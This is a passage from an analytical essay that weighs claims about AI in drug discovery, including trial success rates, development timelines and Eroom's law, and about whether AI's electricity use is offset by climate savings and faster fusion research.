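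Insilico describes its own trial as the first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug, a description that excludes zasocitinib. pharmaphorum's article about the FDA review doesn't mention AI. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, some people will probably call it the first AI drug, which will be true by a loose definition. Approval would be good evidence that software can help chemists find a better molecule for a known target. But patients take zasocitinib every day to control a chronic disease, so it isn't a cure.

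### How often these drugs pass their trials

The most widely quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-derived molecules that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded. Only ten had finished phase 2, and four of those succeeded. The industry averages in the table come mainly from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, which also puts the chance of getting from phase 1 to approval at 8.1%.

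| Stage | AI-derived molecules | Sample | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 88% | 21 of 24 | 52% (other estimates: 40 to 65%) |
| Phase 2 | 40% | 4 of 10 | 29% (other estimates: about 40%) |
| Phase 3 to approval | No record yet | None | About 54%, implied by the other averages |

With so few molecules, the true phase 1 rate could plausibly be from 68% to 97%, and the phase 2 rate from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 rate is probably better than average, but the phase 2 rate could be much better, much worse or no different.

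Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it. Phase 2 tests whether it helps, which depends on whether the chosen target drives the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* infers that AI is good at making molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but hasn't yet made researchers less likely to pick the wrong target. The figures fit that inference, though ten molecules are too few to prove it.

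Even the phase 1 result may make AI look better than it is. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Drugs that pass phase 1 may also go no further. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter trials, dropped it after phase 1 despite its good safety record.

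Still, a better phase 1 success rate would be useful. Taken at face value, the figures give an AI-derived molecule a 35% chance of passing both phase 1 and phase 2, compared with 15% for an ordinary one. The ordinary drug's chance rises to 21% if it is assumed to pass phase 2 as often as AI-derived drugs do, which is 40% of the time. BCG called the overall effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket, and had to assume that AI-derived drugs will do no better than others in phase 3. Khairil and colleagues are more pessimistic and put the overall chance of approval at 8 to 12%, the same as for any drug. Both estimates are partly guesses until more AI-derived drugs have been through phase 3.

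### Scientists' objections to the timelines

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written extensively about AI in medicine, called the five-to-ten-year forecasts "hype" in remarks that Huffington quotes. He said that medicine has no cure for diabetes, Alzheimer's or heart disease, and that there is no precedent for new drugs changing everything so quickly. There are precedents for single diseases, such as hepatitis C, where pills introduced from about 2013 cure more than 95% of people within months. But hepatitis C is caused by a virus, while Topol's examples have no single cause. His argument from history won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Amodei does, that AI will make the next decade unlike any before it.

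Catherine Young, a senior fellow at Harvard's school of public health, objects that cancer is more than 200 diseases with different causes. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, so one new drug for each of 200 cancers would take more than 4,000 candidates. The number could be much lower because some drugs work against many cancers. But only 75 AI-led molecules for all diseases entered trials in the eight years to 2023.

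Huffington's own objection is weaker. She cites an estimate that the way people live, rather than their genes, drives 80% of chronic disease and premature death, and concludes that AI can't cure everything if it ignores human nature. But a drug can treat a disease whatever its cause, as statins do for people with bad diets. Huffington also founded a company that sells programmes for changing behaviour.

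Jeffrey Reid co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, which has read the protein-coding genes of nearly three million people to find drug targets. In *Only a Constellation of Stars*, Reid (2026) writes that the centre has contributed more than 40 targets and drug programmes since 2014, including the target of a cholesterol drug that the FDA approved in 2021. Its founders said they wanted to define targets and improve drug development, which he calls "verbs you can audit". They never promised to cure all disease. He places Isomorphic's mission to "solve all disease" in a 55-year line of such promises from respected institutions, most of which produced useful but ordinary progress. Reid worked for a drug company with a different approach and is proud of it, but he blames the incentives to make big promises rather than anyone's character.

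### The reply that it is too early to tell

Defenders of AI drug discovery can answer that nobody should expect cures yet. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, the year Hassabis founded Isomorphic. Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Insilico says it can take a project from start to clinical testing in 30 months. At that speed, a project that began in mid-2021 and then spent the median time in clinical development would reach approval in about 2032. By this estimate, the lack of approved drugs in 2026 is almost no evidence against the new methods.

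The reply is sound but incomplete. Isomorphic's missed deadline was for starting a trial, not finishing one. Other AI drug companies, including BenevolentAI, Exscientia and Recursion, also date from 2012 or 2013, long before AlphaFold 2. Khairil and colleagues describe how disappointing early clinical results cut the companies' market values and led Recursion to buy Exscientia in 2024. Their first projects used weaker AI than companies have now, so their record may not be a good guide to Isomorphic's.

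By the same arithmetic, the forecasts themselves look hard to meet. At the usual speed, a drug that reaches patients by August 2031, five years after Amodei's post, would have entered trials in early 2023. For the ten-year version, it would have to enter trials by spring 2028, and for Hassabis's decade by about the start of 2027, when Isomorphic may only just have begun its first trial. Faster discovery can't save much of this time. Insilico says it now takes 13 months to choose a candidate, compared with the industry's usual two and a half to four years, which saves at most three years. Both forecasts therefore depend on much shorter trials, as Amodei has implicitly acknowledged by predicting trials of about a year.

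### Results that would test the forecasts

The first test is whether Isomorphic has given a drug to a patient by the end of 2026. Passing would show only that the company can start a trial. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib in March 2027 will affect psoriasis patients more than it affects the argument for building general AI.

Phase 2 results are a better early sign, because AI has yet to show an advantage there. If the true success rate for AI-derived drugs were 60% rather than 40%, researchers would need about 50 of them to finish phase 2 to be fairly confident of the difference. With 67 molecules already in trials in 2023, that many could finish by about 2030. A rate still near 40% by then would suggest that AI was making better molecules without finding better targets. Rentosertib's phase 3 results, due no earlier than late 2028, will be the first large test of a target and a molecule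 that both came from AI, though neither success nor failure would prove much about other diseases.

If Amodei's forecast is on track, trials of potential cures, not just treatments that slow a disease, should be under way by the end of 2028 for most of the illnesses he has named. At least a few promising drugs should also have gone from first patient to approval in about two years. If neither has happened by then, cures for "most human disease" by 2036 will be very unlikely. If both have, Topol's argument from precedent will look much weaker.

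The final test needs a definition that both sides accept beforehand. "Most disease" could mean most of the thousands of named diseases, many of them rare, or most of the healthy years that people lose to illness. The second is closer to what patients care about. A fair standard would be that, by August 2036, regulators have approved treatments for conditions that together account for more than half of those lost years, and that these treatments leave most patients free of disease without lifelong medication. Hassabis's forecast, which he qualified with "maybe", is easier to refute, since "all disease" fails if a single common illness remains incurable in 2035. Altman and Ellison gave no dates, so no outcome by any given year could prove them wrong.

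## Is intelligence what medical research lacks?

Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts both depend on new treatments reaching patients much faster than they do now. Whether AI can achieve that depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of good thinking and how much comes from waiting for results from cells, animals and patients.

### From idea to approval

The table follows a typical drug after researchers have picked a target. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) reports the times and pass rates for the first four stages, which come from a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues based on data from large drug companies. The other figures come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Costs are in 2018 dollars for each candidate that reaches the stage, and the $12 million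 covers later laboratory work as well as animal tests. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Stage | Time | Pass rate | Cost | Could better reasoning shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 12 months | 80% | No figure | Yes |
| Turn it into a promising lead | 18 months | 75% | No figure | Yes |
| Refine the lead | 24 months | 85% | No figure | Yes |
| Test it in cells and animals | 12 months | 69% | $12 million | Partly |
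| Phase 1 | 17 months | 60% | $7 million | Slightly |
| Phase 2 | 27 months | 36% | $21 million | Partly, with earlier signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | 26 months | 66% | $89 million | Partly, if the drug's effect is large |
| FDA review | 16 months | 88% | $3 million | Partly |

The times add up to 152 months, or 12.7 years. The first five and a half years pass before anyone takes the drug, and *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* gives the same figure for this early work. Only about one project in 23 completes the whole process.

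### If discovery took no time at all

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Discovery and laboratory testing take 66 of the 152 months, so p is 0.43. If AI made them ten times as fast, the whole process would be 1.6 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the whole process would be only 1.8 times as fast, and a drug would arrive after 7.2 years instead of 12.7. A cancer drug would take 8.4 years, because cancer trials last longer.

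Saving five and a half years would matter a great deal to a patient, but the gain would happen only once. After that, the number of new drugs each year would rise only if more candidates entered trials or more of them passed. Making the whole process ten times as fast would cut it to 15 months, which is less than the average FDA review alone takes.

According to *Must AI cure cancer?*, Goldman Sachs expects a smaller saving of about three years. About half of that would come from discovery, and much of the rest from recruiting patients and analysing trial data faster.

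### If fewer candidates failed

AI could also help by sending better candidates into trials. At present about one in eight of those that enter phase 1 wins approval, and phase 2 eliminates the most. Kimmitt and Vieira cite a count of phase 2 and phase 3 failures between 2013 and 2015, in which 52% of the drugs failed because they didn't work well enough and 24% because they weren't safe. Most of the rest failed for strategic or commercial reasons, which better science may not fix. (New antibiotics, to take an example of Javorsky's that Marcus repeats, are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly.)

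Suppose a company tests one drug candidate at a time against a disease and always has another ready when one fails. At today's pass rates, it would take an average of 27 years to get from the start of its first trial to its first approval. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 72%, the average would fall to 16 years. That saves 11 years, twice as much as instant discovery would, even though each trial takes as long as before. The saving is smaller for diseases where companies test many candidates at once.

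The costs give a similar result. Including failures, the cost per approved drug works out to about $454 million from the table. If laboratory work were free, it would fall to $315 million, and the same budget would pay for 1.4 times as many drugs. If every candidate succeeded, it would fall to $132 million, and the budget would pay for 3.4 times as many. Faster discovery looks somewhat better after including the cost of tying up money for years, but success rates still have much more room to improve.

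Bender and Cortés-Ciriano also concluded, in the first part of *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), that choosing the right compound to take forward matters more than speed or cost. They complained that AI researchers had concentrated on how to make a compound rather than which one to make. K. Z. Szalay of Turbine.AI estimated in an OECD essay, *AI in drug discovery*, that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every stage would halve a project's cost. The saving is closer to a third using Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, which leave out the earliest stages.

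So far, AI-derived molecules have done well in phase 1 trials but have not clearly beaten the average in phase 2. Goldman Sachs puts the overall success rate of about 100 AI-developed candidates at 10%, compared with 6% historically. Few such drugs have finished phase 3, so that figure must be partly a projection.

### Eroom's law

Drug companies' tools have improved for decades, but the results have been disappointing. According to Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), a chemist in 2000 could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as one in 1980, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years.

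Jack Scannell and his co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Companies spent far more on each drug over those 60 years, though they didn't produce fewer drugs. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 and have roughly doubled since. Productivity has recovered a little, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer people.

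Researchers disagree about the cause. They may have already found the easy drugs. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, doubts that they are running out of possibilities, because countless molecules are still untried and plenty of targets are unused. He puts more weight on competition from old drugs. Once a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap but works as well as ever, so a new one has to be better to sell. Generics now fill over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994, and they push companies towards diseases that nobody has yet treated successfully. Doctors have also given up some productive but unethical methods, such as treating patients as experimental material, as some did in the 1950s and 1960s.

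Scannell's other explanation is that the tests researchers use to choose drugs have become worse at predicting what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley call this predictive validity, and measure it as the correlation between a drug candidate's score on a test and its later performance in people. In a simple version of their model, one candidate in 100 is good and a company keeps the top-scoring 1%. About 9% of the candidates it keeps are good if the correlation is 0.4, and about 13% if it is 0.5. To reach 13% with the weaker test, the company would have to screen five or six times as many candidates. The better test's advantage grows when good candidates are rarer, and Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in screening capacity.

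The best tests also tend to become commercially useless once they have led to good drugs. Animal tests for high blood pressure worked so well that the drugs they led to are good and now sold as cheap generics. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the laboratory models are poor.

Scannell expects AI to help medical research only modestly in the near term, because he thinks researchers have plenty of ideas but lack a reliable way to tell which are good. AI would be a more obvious remedy for a shortage of ideas. He wrote before the general-purpose models of 2026, but a model that learns from poor tests inherits their faults. But his argument also shows that AI could achieve a lot if it predicted patients' responses even slightly better than tests in mice do.

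### The data that nobody has

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, but cancer researchers can't build an equivalent just by collecting existing files, because much of the information they need doesn't exist. The AI news site Transformer points out that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, and researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Szalay adds that a patient's tumour has probably changed by the next visit, so when training an AI system it counts as a different patient's.

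Existing records are often in poor condition. *Transformer*'s writer, who trained as a neuroscientist less than ten years ago, learned to record surgical measurements in an ordinary notebook. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe says companies have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can. In a companion paper, Bender and Cortés-Ciriano warn that drug-discovery data differ in quantity and character from data in other fields.

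The most important measurements are the slowest. It takes five years to find out whether a patient stays free of cancer for five years. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says it isn't practical to scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

Some of these shortages are temporary. Several biotechnology companies now run large numbers of experiments to produce data for AI, some using robots to test hundreds of tissue samples at once. These efforts will help most with questions that researchers can answer by testing tissue samples.

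### Where better reasoning would help

Choosing better targets is probably the most valuable thing AI could do, since about half of the drugs that fail in late trials fail because they don't work. Scannell thinks productivity has already improved since 2010, partly because genetic methods let researchers match a drug to patients who share the same fault. Those methods required cheap DNA sequencing as well as clever analysis.

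AI can already help with the routine work of a trial. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials more abundant, accepts that AI can draft regulatory submissions, choose hospitals and match patients to trials, but she expects only marginal gains without reform.

AI might also help find surrogate endpoints, early measures that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit. Teslo cites a study of cancer research spending in which each year saved in bringing a drug to market raised investment by 7 to 23%. But a new surrogate requires more than reasoning. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a measure for osteoporosis drugs, and Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than difficult science.

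Robots could remove some of the waiting in laboratories. They already do simple, repetitive jobs, but Kimmel says they struggle with biology experiments that need constant small adjustments by hand. He thinks superintelligence combined with better hardware could make laboratories more autonomous.

### Amodei and Teslo on trial reform

Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay that regulators assume most candidate drugs will fail and many will be unsafe, which is one reason approval takes seven to eight years. He expects AI to produce more drugs with larger effects, and thinks they will "jam or overload" the present system. Some of those drugs could be tested in smaller trials, since a drug with twice the effect generally needs about a quarter as many patients to prove it. Amodei proposes new standards of evidence, and also wants regulators to avoid "a posture of excessive skepticism" towards treatments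 that work very well.

Teslo was responding to Amodei's earlier suggestion, in his interview with Patel, that trials might take only a year. She argues that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial, and her main example is osteoporosis. An unusually good test in rats helps researchers pick osteoporosis drugs, and 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. Proving that a drug prevents fractures typically takes 10,000 to 16,000 people, three to five years and $500 million to $1 billion, and she says that cost has driven investors away.

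Osteoporosis is good evidence that reliable candidates aren't enough, but slow trials may not be the whole explanation. Doctors already have cheap, effective osteoporosis drugs, so Scannell's theory also predicts that companies would lose interest. Amodei's partial reply is that if a drug prevented twice as many fractures, a trial would need to observe far fewer of them to prove its benefit, so a trial of the same size could finish sooner. But that improvement would be hard to achieve when existing drugs already work.

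Teslo wants more early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in people. Better AI predictions require this human data, which animal studies can't provide. She recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. The drawback is one less independent check before a drug's first use in people, although the regulator can still stop an unsafe trial.

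Both want better surrogate endpoints, and they disagree mostly about how much to trust AI-designed drugs. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, isn't evidence that a drug will help patients. The record supports that caution, since about a third of the drugs that enter phase 3 never reach FDA review, despite promising phase 2 results. Amodei's case for requiring less evidence for new drugs will be strong only when AI-designed drugs have a much better record, but Teslo's faster early trials would be useful even without that improvement.

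### Signs to look for by 2030

The quickest test, which wouldn't need any new drugs, would be for AI companies and experienced drug developers to publish, before the results are known, their predictions of which phase 2 trials will succeed. If the AI predictions were much better, that would mean medicine has been missing out on many successful drugs because of poor judgement. If they were no better, either the models still reason badly about biology or the data needed to predict the results don't exist.

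Comparing diseases would help separate those two explanations. If intelligence is the main limit, AI should raise phase 2 success rates for Alzheimer's as well as for blood cancers, where doctors have good early measures. If measurement is the main limit, the gains should be mostly in blood cancers and other diseases with plenty of data.

Researchers should also compare the number of drug candidates entering phase 1 with the number that pass phase 2. If AI doubles the number entering phase 1 but the number passing phase 2 hardly changes, then discovery wasn't what held medicine back. The time from first human trial to approval, now about seven years, is worth tracking too, but researchers would have to compare AI-designed drugs with others tested under the same rules, because regulatory reform could also shorten that time. New drugs per research dollar, the measure behind Eroom's law, will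 change too slowly to be much use by 2030.

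## Can promised climate and fusion gains justify AI's electricity use?

Supporters of general AI also promise that it will help stop climate change and make fusion power practical. But data centres still run largely on electricity from fossil fuels, so AI is already adding to the emissions it is supposed to cut. The promise justifies building general AI only if it would prevent more emissions than it causes, and if narrow tools could not have achieved the same reduction.

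### Three claims about AI and energy

In early October 2024, Eric Schmidt made the remark about AI and the climate that AI Now criticised. He was speaking at a conference hosted by a think tank he funds. Business Insider reported that he expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway and said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI.

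Schmidt has a point about scale. Data centres produce only about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, according to *AI and climate change*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), so restricting them would not come close to meeting the climate goals. But cutting emissions is still worthwhile if the goals are missed, because less warming does less harm. Governments also have options besides his two, such as letting companies build data centres on condition that they pay for new clean power.

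Sam Altman has talked about fusion mainly as something AI needs. At a Bloomberg event in Davos in January 2024, he said that future AI would use far more power than people expected, and that this would take a breakthrough, such as fusion or much cheaper solar power and storage. He also backs Helion Energy, an American fusion company. On this account, the AI he wants requires fusion, so he can't also count fusion as a benefit of that AI without showing that AI helped produce it.

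Google made the most precise claim, saying research showed that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, as much as the European Union emits in a year. The figure spread widely, including through a December 2023 Fortune article by Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, and Rich Lesser, global chair of the consulting firm BCG (Brandt and Lesser, 2023).

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) traces the figure to a 2021 blog post by BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". So Lesser was helping to publicise his own firm's estimate. Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are also a poor sample of the world economy, since they probably have more money, better data and more interest in the problem than most. Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in a policy roadmap for the European Union.

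### The electricity and the possible savings

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase, or about 386 terawatt-hours. Some planned data centres will never open because grid connections, chips and power equipment are in short supply.

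The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if people adopted them widely. Most of the savings would come from small improvements to ordinary equipment. Software that controls heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of a building's energy, better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% in transport, and a better mix of fuels can raise a cement works' efficiency by more than 2%. AI can also spot methane leaks in satellite data, so oil and gas companies can repair them sooner.

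Google's lower figure of 5% would be nearly 3,000 million tonnes, about twice the IEA's estimate and five years earlier.

The IEA's estimate depends on wide adoption, but the agency says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure this. Without the right conditions, it says, the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Many building owners and factories lack the necessary data, equipment or skilled staff, and some face regulatory or security restrictions. People may also respond to efficiency by using more energy. For instance, emissions could rise if passengers switch from trains to self-driving cars. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia also reported that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to companies with a focus on AI.

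Existing AI applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, according to a 2026 update from the agency reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That equals roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours, seven times the expected growth in data centres' electricity use.

### A ledger of emissions

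The added emissions equal the added electricity multiplied by its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. In 2024 data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours and caused about 180 million tonnes of emissions, or about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. The table uses that figure, along with a lower one for a cleaner grid and a higher one for a grid that runs mostly on coal.

| Assumed carbon intensity | Added by all data centres in 2030 | Added by AI facilities in 2030 |
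|---|---|---|
| 300 grams per kWh | 155 million tonnes | 116 million tonnes |
| 430 grams per kWh | 221 million tonnes | 166 million tonnes |
| 900 grams per kWh | 464 million tonnes | 348 million tonnes |

In the middle case, achieving about a sixth of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of potential savings would offset the emissions from data centre growth. Even with electricity mostly from coal, a third would be enough. The savings are for 2035 and the data centre growth is for a different year, but the IEA's own comparison for 2035 is similar. It puts the potential savings at four times the total emissions of data centres in its main scenario, and three times in a scenario where AI grows faster.

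These figures are incomplete. The IEA's estimate doesn't count backup generators, and e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* notes that it also leaves out making the chips, steel and cement. But a company could bring its added emissions from electricity close to zero by paying for enough new wind, solar or nuclear power to match its extra use hour by hour. Buying certificates from existing wind farms would not do this.

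AI as a whole could easily save more carbon than it emits. That doesn't yet justify the growth in its electricity use, because most of the savings may come from AI that uses very little electricity.

### Which kind of AI the savings come from

Joshi's report tests this by classifying claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. In September and October 2025, he found 154 such claims in eight prominent documents. He classed 150 of them (97%) as involving "traditional" AI, such as forecasting, image recognition and robots, which is close to narrow AI. Only four involved chatbots or other general tools for consumers, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One of these was that an AI assistant helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which reduces emissions only if the resulting code leads to a reduction.

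Joshi also checked the evidence behind each claim. Of the claims, 26% cited published academic papers, 29% cited company publications, 8% cited the media, institutions or unpublished papers, and 36% cited nothing. Some of the references were very weak. For example, the IEA wrote that AI tools could prevent up to half of building material waste, but its source was the website of a company that sells construction estimates, and the website gave no evidence for the figure.

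The sample is narrower than the report's title suggests. Four of the eight documents came from Microsoft or one of its executives, two were chapters of the same IEA report, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Thorne explains in *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* that civil society groups commissioned the work. Its tone is campaigning. A claim without a citation can still be true, and Joshi did not examine the mathematical models behind the largest estimates, including the IEA's.

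The finding that most of the claims concern traditional AI is more reliable. Joshi couldn't place 17 claims in a specific category and counted them as traditional. Even if all 17 were about general chatbots, the traditional share would still be 86%.

The table roughly splits emissions and claimed savings between generative and traditional AI. Joshi cites scenarios by the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI, mostly chatbots and programs that produce images or video, uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity in 2030 as traditional AI. The table applies that ratio to the 166 million tonnes from AI facilities. It also assumes that every claim in Joshi's sample saves the same amount of carbon, which is certainly wrong but gives a starting point.

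| | Narrow AI | General-purpose and other generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's electricity | 7 to 14% | 86 to 93% |
| Added emissions in 2030 | 11 to 24 million tonnes | 142 to 155 million tonnes |
| Possible savings in 2035 | About 1,360 million tonnes | About 40 million tonnes |

On these assumptions, the gains from narrow AI justify its electricity use many times over, but those from general AI do not. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded Climate Change AI, wrote in a post that Joshi quotes, "We can have the former without the latter."

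The best reply is that narrow tools may get installed because of general models. The IEA lists a shortage of digital skills as one barrier, and an AI agent could write the control software for a school that can't afford an engineer. Joshi's method would count that saving under narrow AI. His documents also date from 2025 or earlier, and general models have become far better at such work since then. If the full saving of 1,400 million tonnes came about, general models would need to be responsible for only about 11% of it to offset their own added emissions. If a quarter of it came about, they would need to be responsible for more than 40%. That is much harder to believe, because better software doesn't give a factory the sensors it lacks or a reason to share its data.

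### DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems

The IEA's estimate leaves out breakthrough discoveries, and fusion is the breakthrough AI companies mention most. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CFS is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. It hopes SPARC will be the first magnetic fusion machine to release more energy from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma.

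The two companies work together on three problems, starting with simulation. DeepMind's program TORAX models how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of a plasma. The simulator for DeepMind's earlier experiments in Lausanne did not model this. TORAX is "differentiable", meaning it can calculate how a small change in each setting would change the result. An optimising program can use these calculations to adjust the settings in the right direction. CFS can use TORAX to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts. A manager at CFS said it had saved "countless hours" in setting up simulations.

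They also use AI to search for good settings for the coil currents, the heating power and the timing of fuel injections, which have too many combinations for operators to try by hand. DeepMind's programs test combinations in TORAX and look for those that produce the most fusion power within the machine's limits. The searches can use reinforcement learning or AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's general-purpose Gemini models propose and improve computer code.

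The third problem is heat control. SPARC's exhaust will strike a small area of the wall with enough heat to damage it. One remedy is to sweep the exhaust back and forth with magnets, and the partners are investigating whether reinforcement learning can find a good way to do this while the machine runs.

All of this is useful engineering, but everything except AlphaEvolve is narrow AI. Neither company says in its announcement how much better AlphaEvolve's searches are than ordinary ones, or how many months AI will take off the schedule.

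Google may do more for fusion as a customer. It has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from CFS's first power plant, ARC, according to the company's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next*. That is half of ARC's planned output. A guaranteed buyer makes it easier to raise money for an untested kind of power plant. CFS had raised $4 billion by August 2026, about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has attracted, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). AI's demand for electricity may therefore bring fusion closer, which is a real benefit of the data-centre boom, though any large buyer of electricity could provide it.

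### When fusion power could arrive

SPARC's schedule has slipped slightly. When the partnership began in October 2025, Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* reported that the machine would be fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. Fusion Energy Base reported that by summer 2026 it was about 80% built, and that the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, expected construction to finish in early to mid 2027.

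SPARC's first pulses will only show that the machine can make a plasma, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own blog. Operators will then gradually raise the power until Q, the energy from fusion divided by the energy needed to sustain the plasma, exceeds 1. CFS designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10, which leaves a comfortable margin if the physics is right. But SPARC will not generate electricity, and Q doesn't count all the energy a power station needs to run.

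Helion's dates have moved further. It once said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, and that its first power plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft by 2028. Its target for full power is now the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the goal for Polaris is now just to turn some fusion energy into electricity, which is much easier than producing more than the machine uses. Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question the design. One of them, Timothée Nicolas, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he is pessimistic about every fusion company. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before its fuel cools, and much more efficiently than older estimates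 suggest.

| Event | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SPARC's first plasma | 2027 |
| Helion's Orion begins "initial operations" | 2028 |
| Data centres reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year | 2030 |
| Orion reaches its full 50 megawatts | End of 2030 |
| ARC supplies about 400 megawatts to the grid | Early 2030s |

Even if every company keeps to its schedule, fusion will supply almost none of the growth in demand before 2031. Running 90% of the time, ARC would produce about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, so meeting the growth expected by 2030 would take about 160 such plants. Altman wants to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week, and ARC could power what would be built in less than three days at that rate.

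Meanwhile, if data centres' electricity use rises steadily from 2025 to 2030 at today's carbon intensity, they will emit about 660 million tonnes more over those five years than if their use stayed at its 2025 level. One ARC plant replacing electricity of the same carbon intensity would save about 1.4 million tonnes a year.

Fusion could still offset those emissions later. If the world eventually builds 500 plants like ARC and AI brings each into service a year sooner, that would save about 680 million tonnes, enough to cancel the extra emissions up to 2030 but not those that continue afterwards. This is possible, but it requires fusion to work, to be cheap enough to build hundreds of times, and to arrive measurably sooner because of general AI rather than narrow tools.

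### Measurements that would settle the balance

AI companies could fairly quickly establish how much electricity AI uses and the emissions it causes. Joshi notes that Meta, Microsoft and Google all name AI as a main cause of their growing energy use, but that none publishes a useful figure for AI's share of that growth. Google has estimated the energy and emissions of a single chatbot query, so a company-wide estimate should be possible. Each company could report the electricity it uses each year to train and run general models and, separately, narrow ones, along with the actual carbon intensity of the local grid at the time.

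Savings are harder to measure because they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. For example, Google said in its 2025 environmental report that a mapping tool for rooftop solar panels would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. But Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure included everything the panels would save, even panels that people would have installed anyway. Even if all of those savings were due to Google's tool, AI companies would need nearly 28 savings of that size to offset the 166 million tonnes in the ledger.

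Building controls would make a good first test. A company with several hundred similar buildings could install AI controls in half of them, chosen at random, and have an outside group compare the energy bills for two years. A third group of buildings, where a general model had designed and installed the controls, would show whether such models help spread the savings. If they made installation cheap enough for many more owners to adopt the controls, general AI would deserve much of the credit.

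Once SPARC is running, CFS could do a similar test for fusion. It could alternate between settings from AlphaEvolve, a conventional search and its own engineers, then publish how much fusion power each set produced. If AlphaEvolve's settings reached the same power in far fewer attempts, the companies would have their first direct evidence that a general model can speed up the development of fusion.

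## Promising cures while warning of biological weapons

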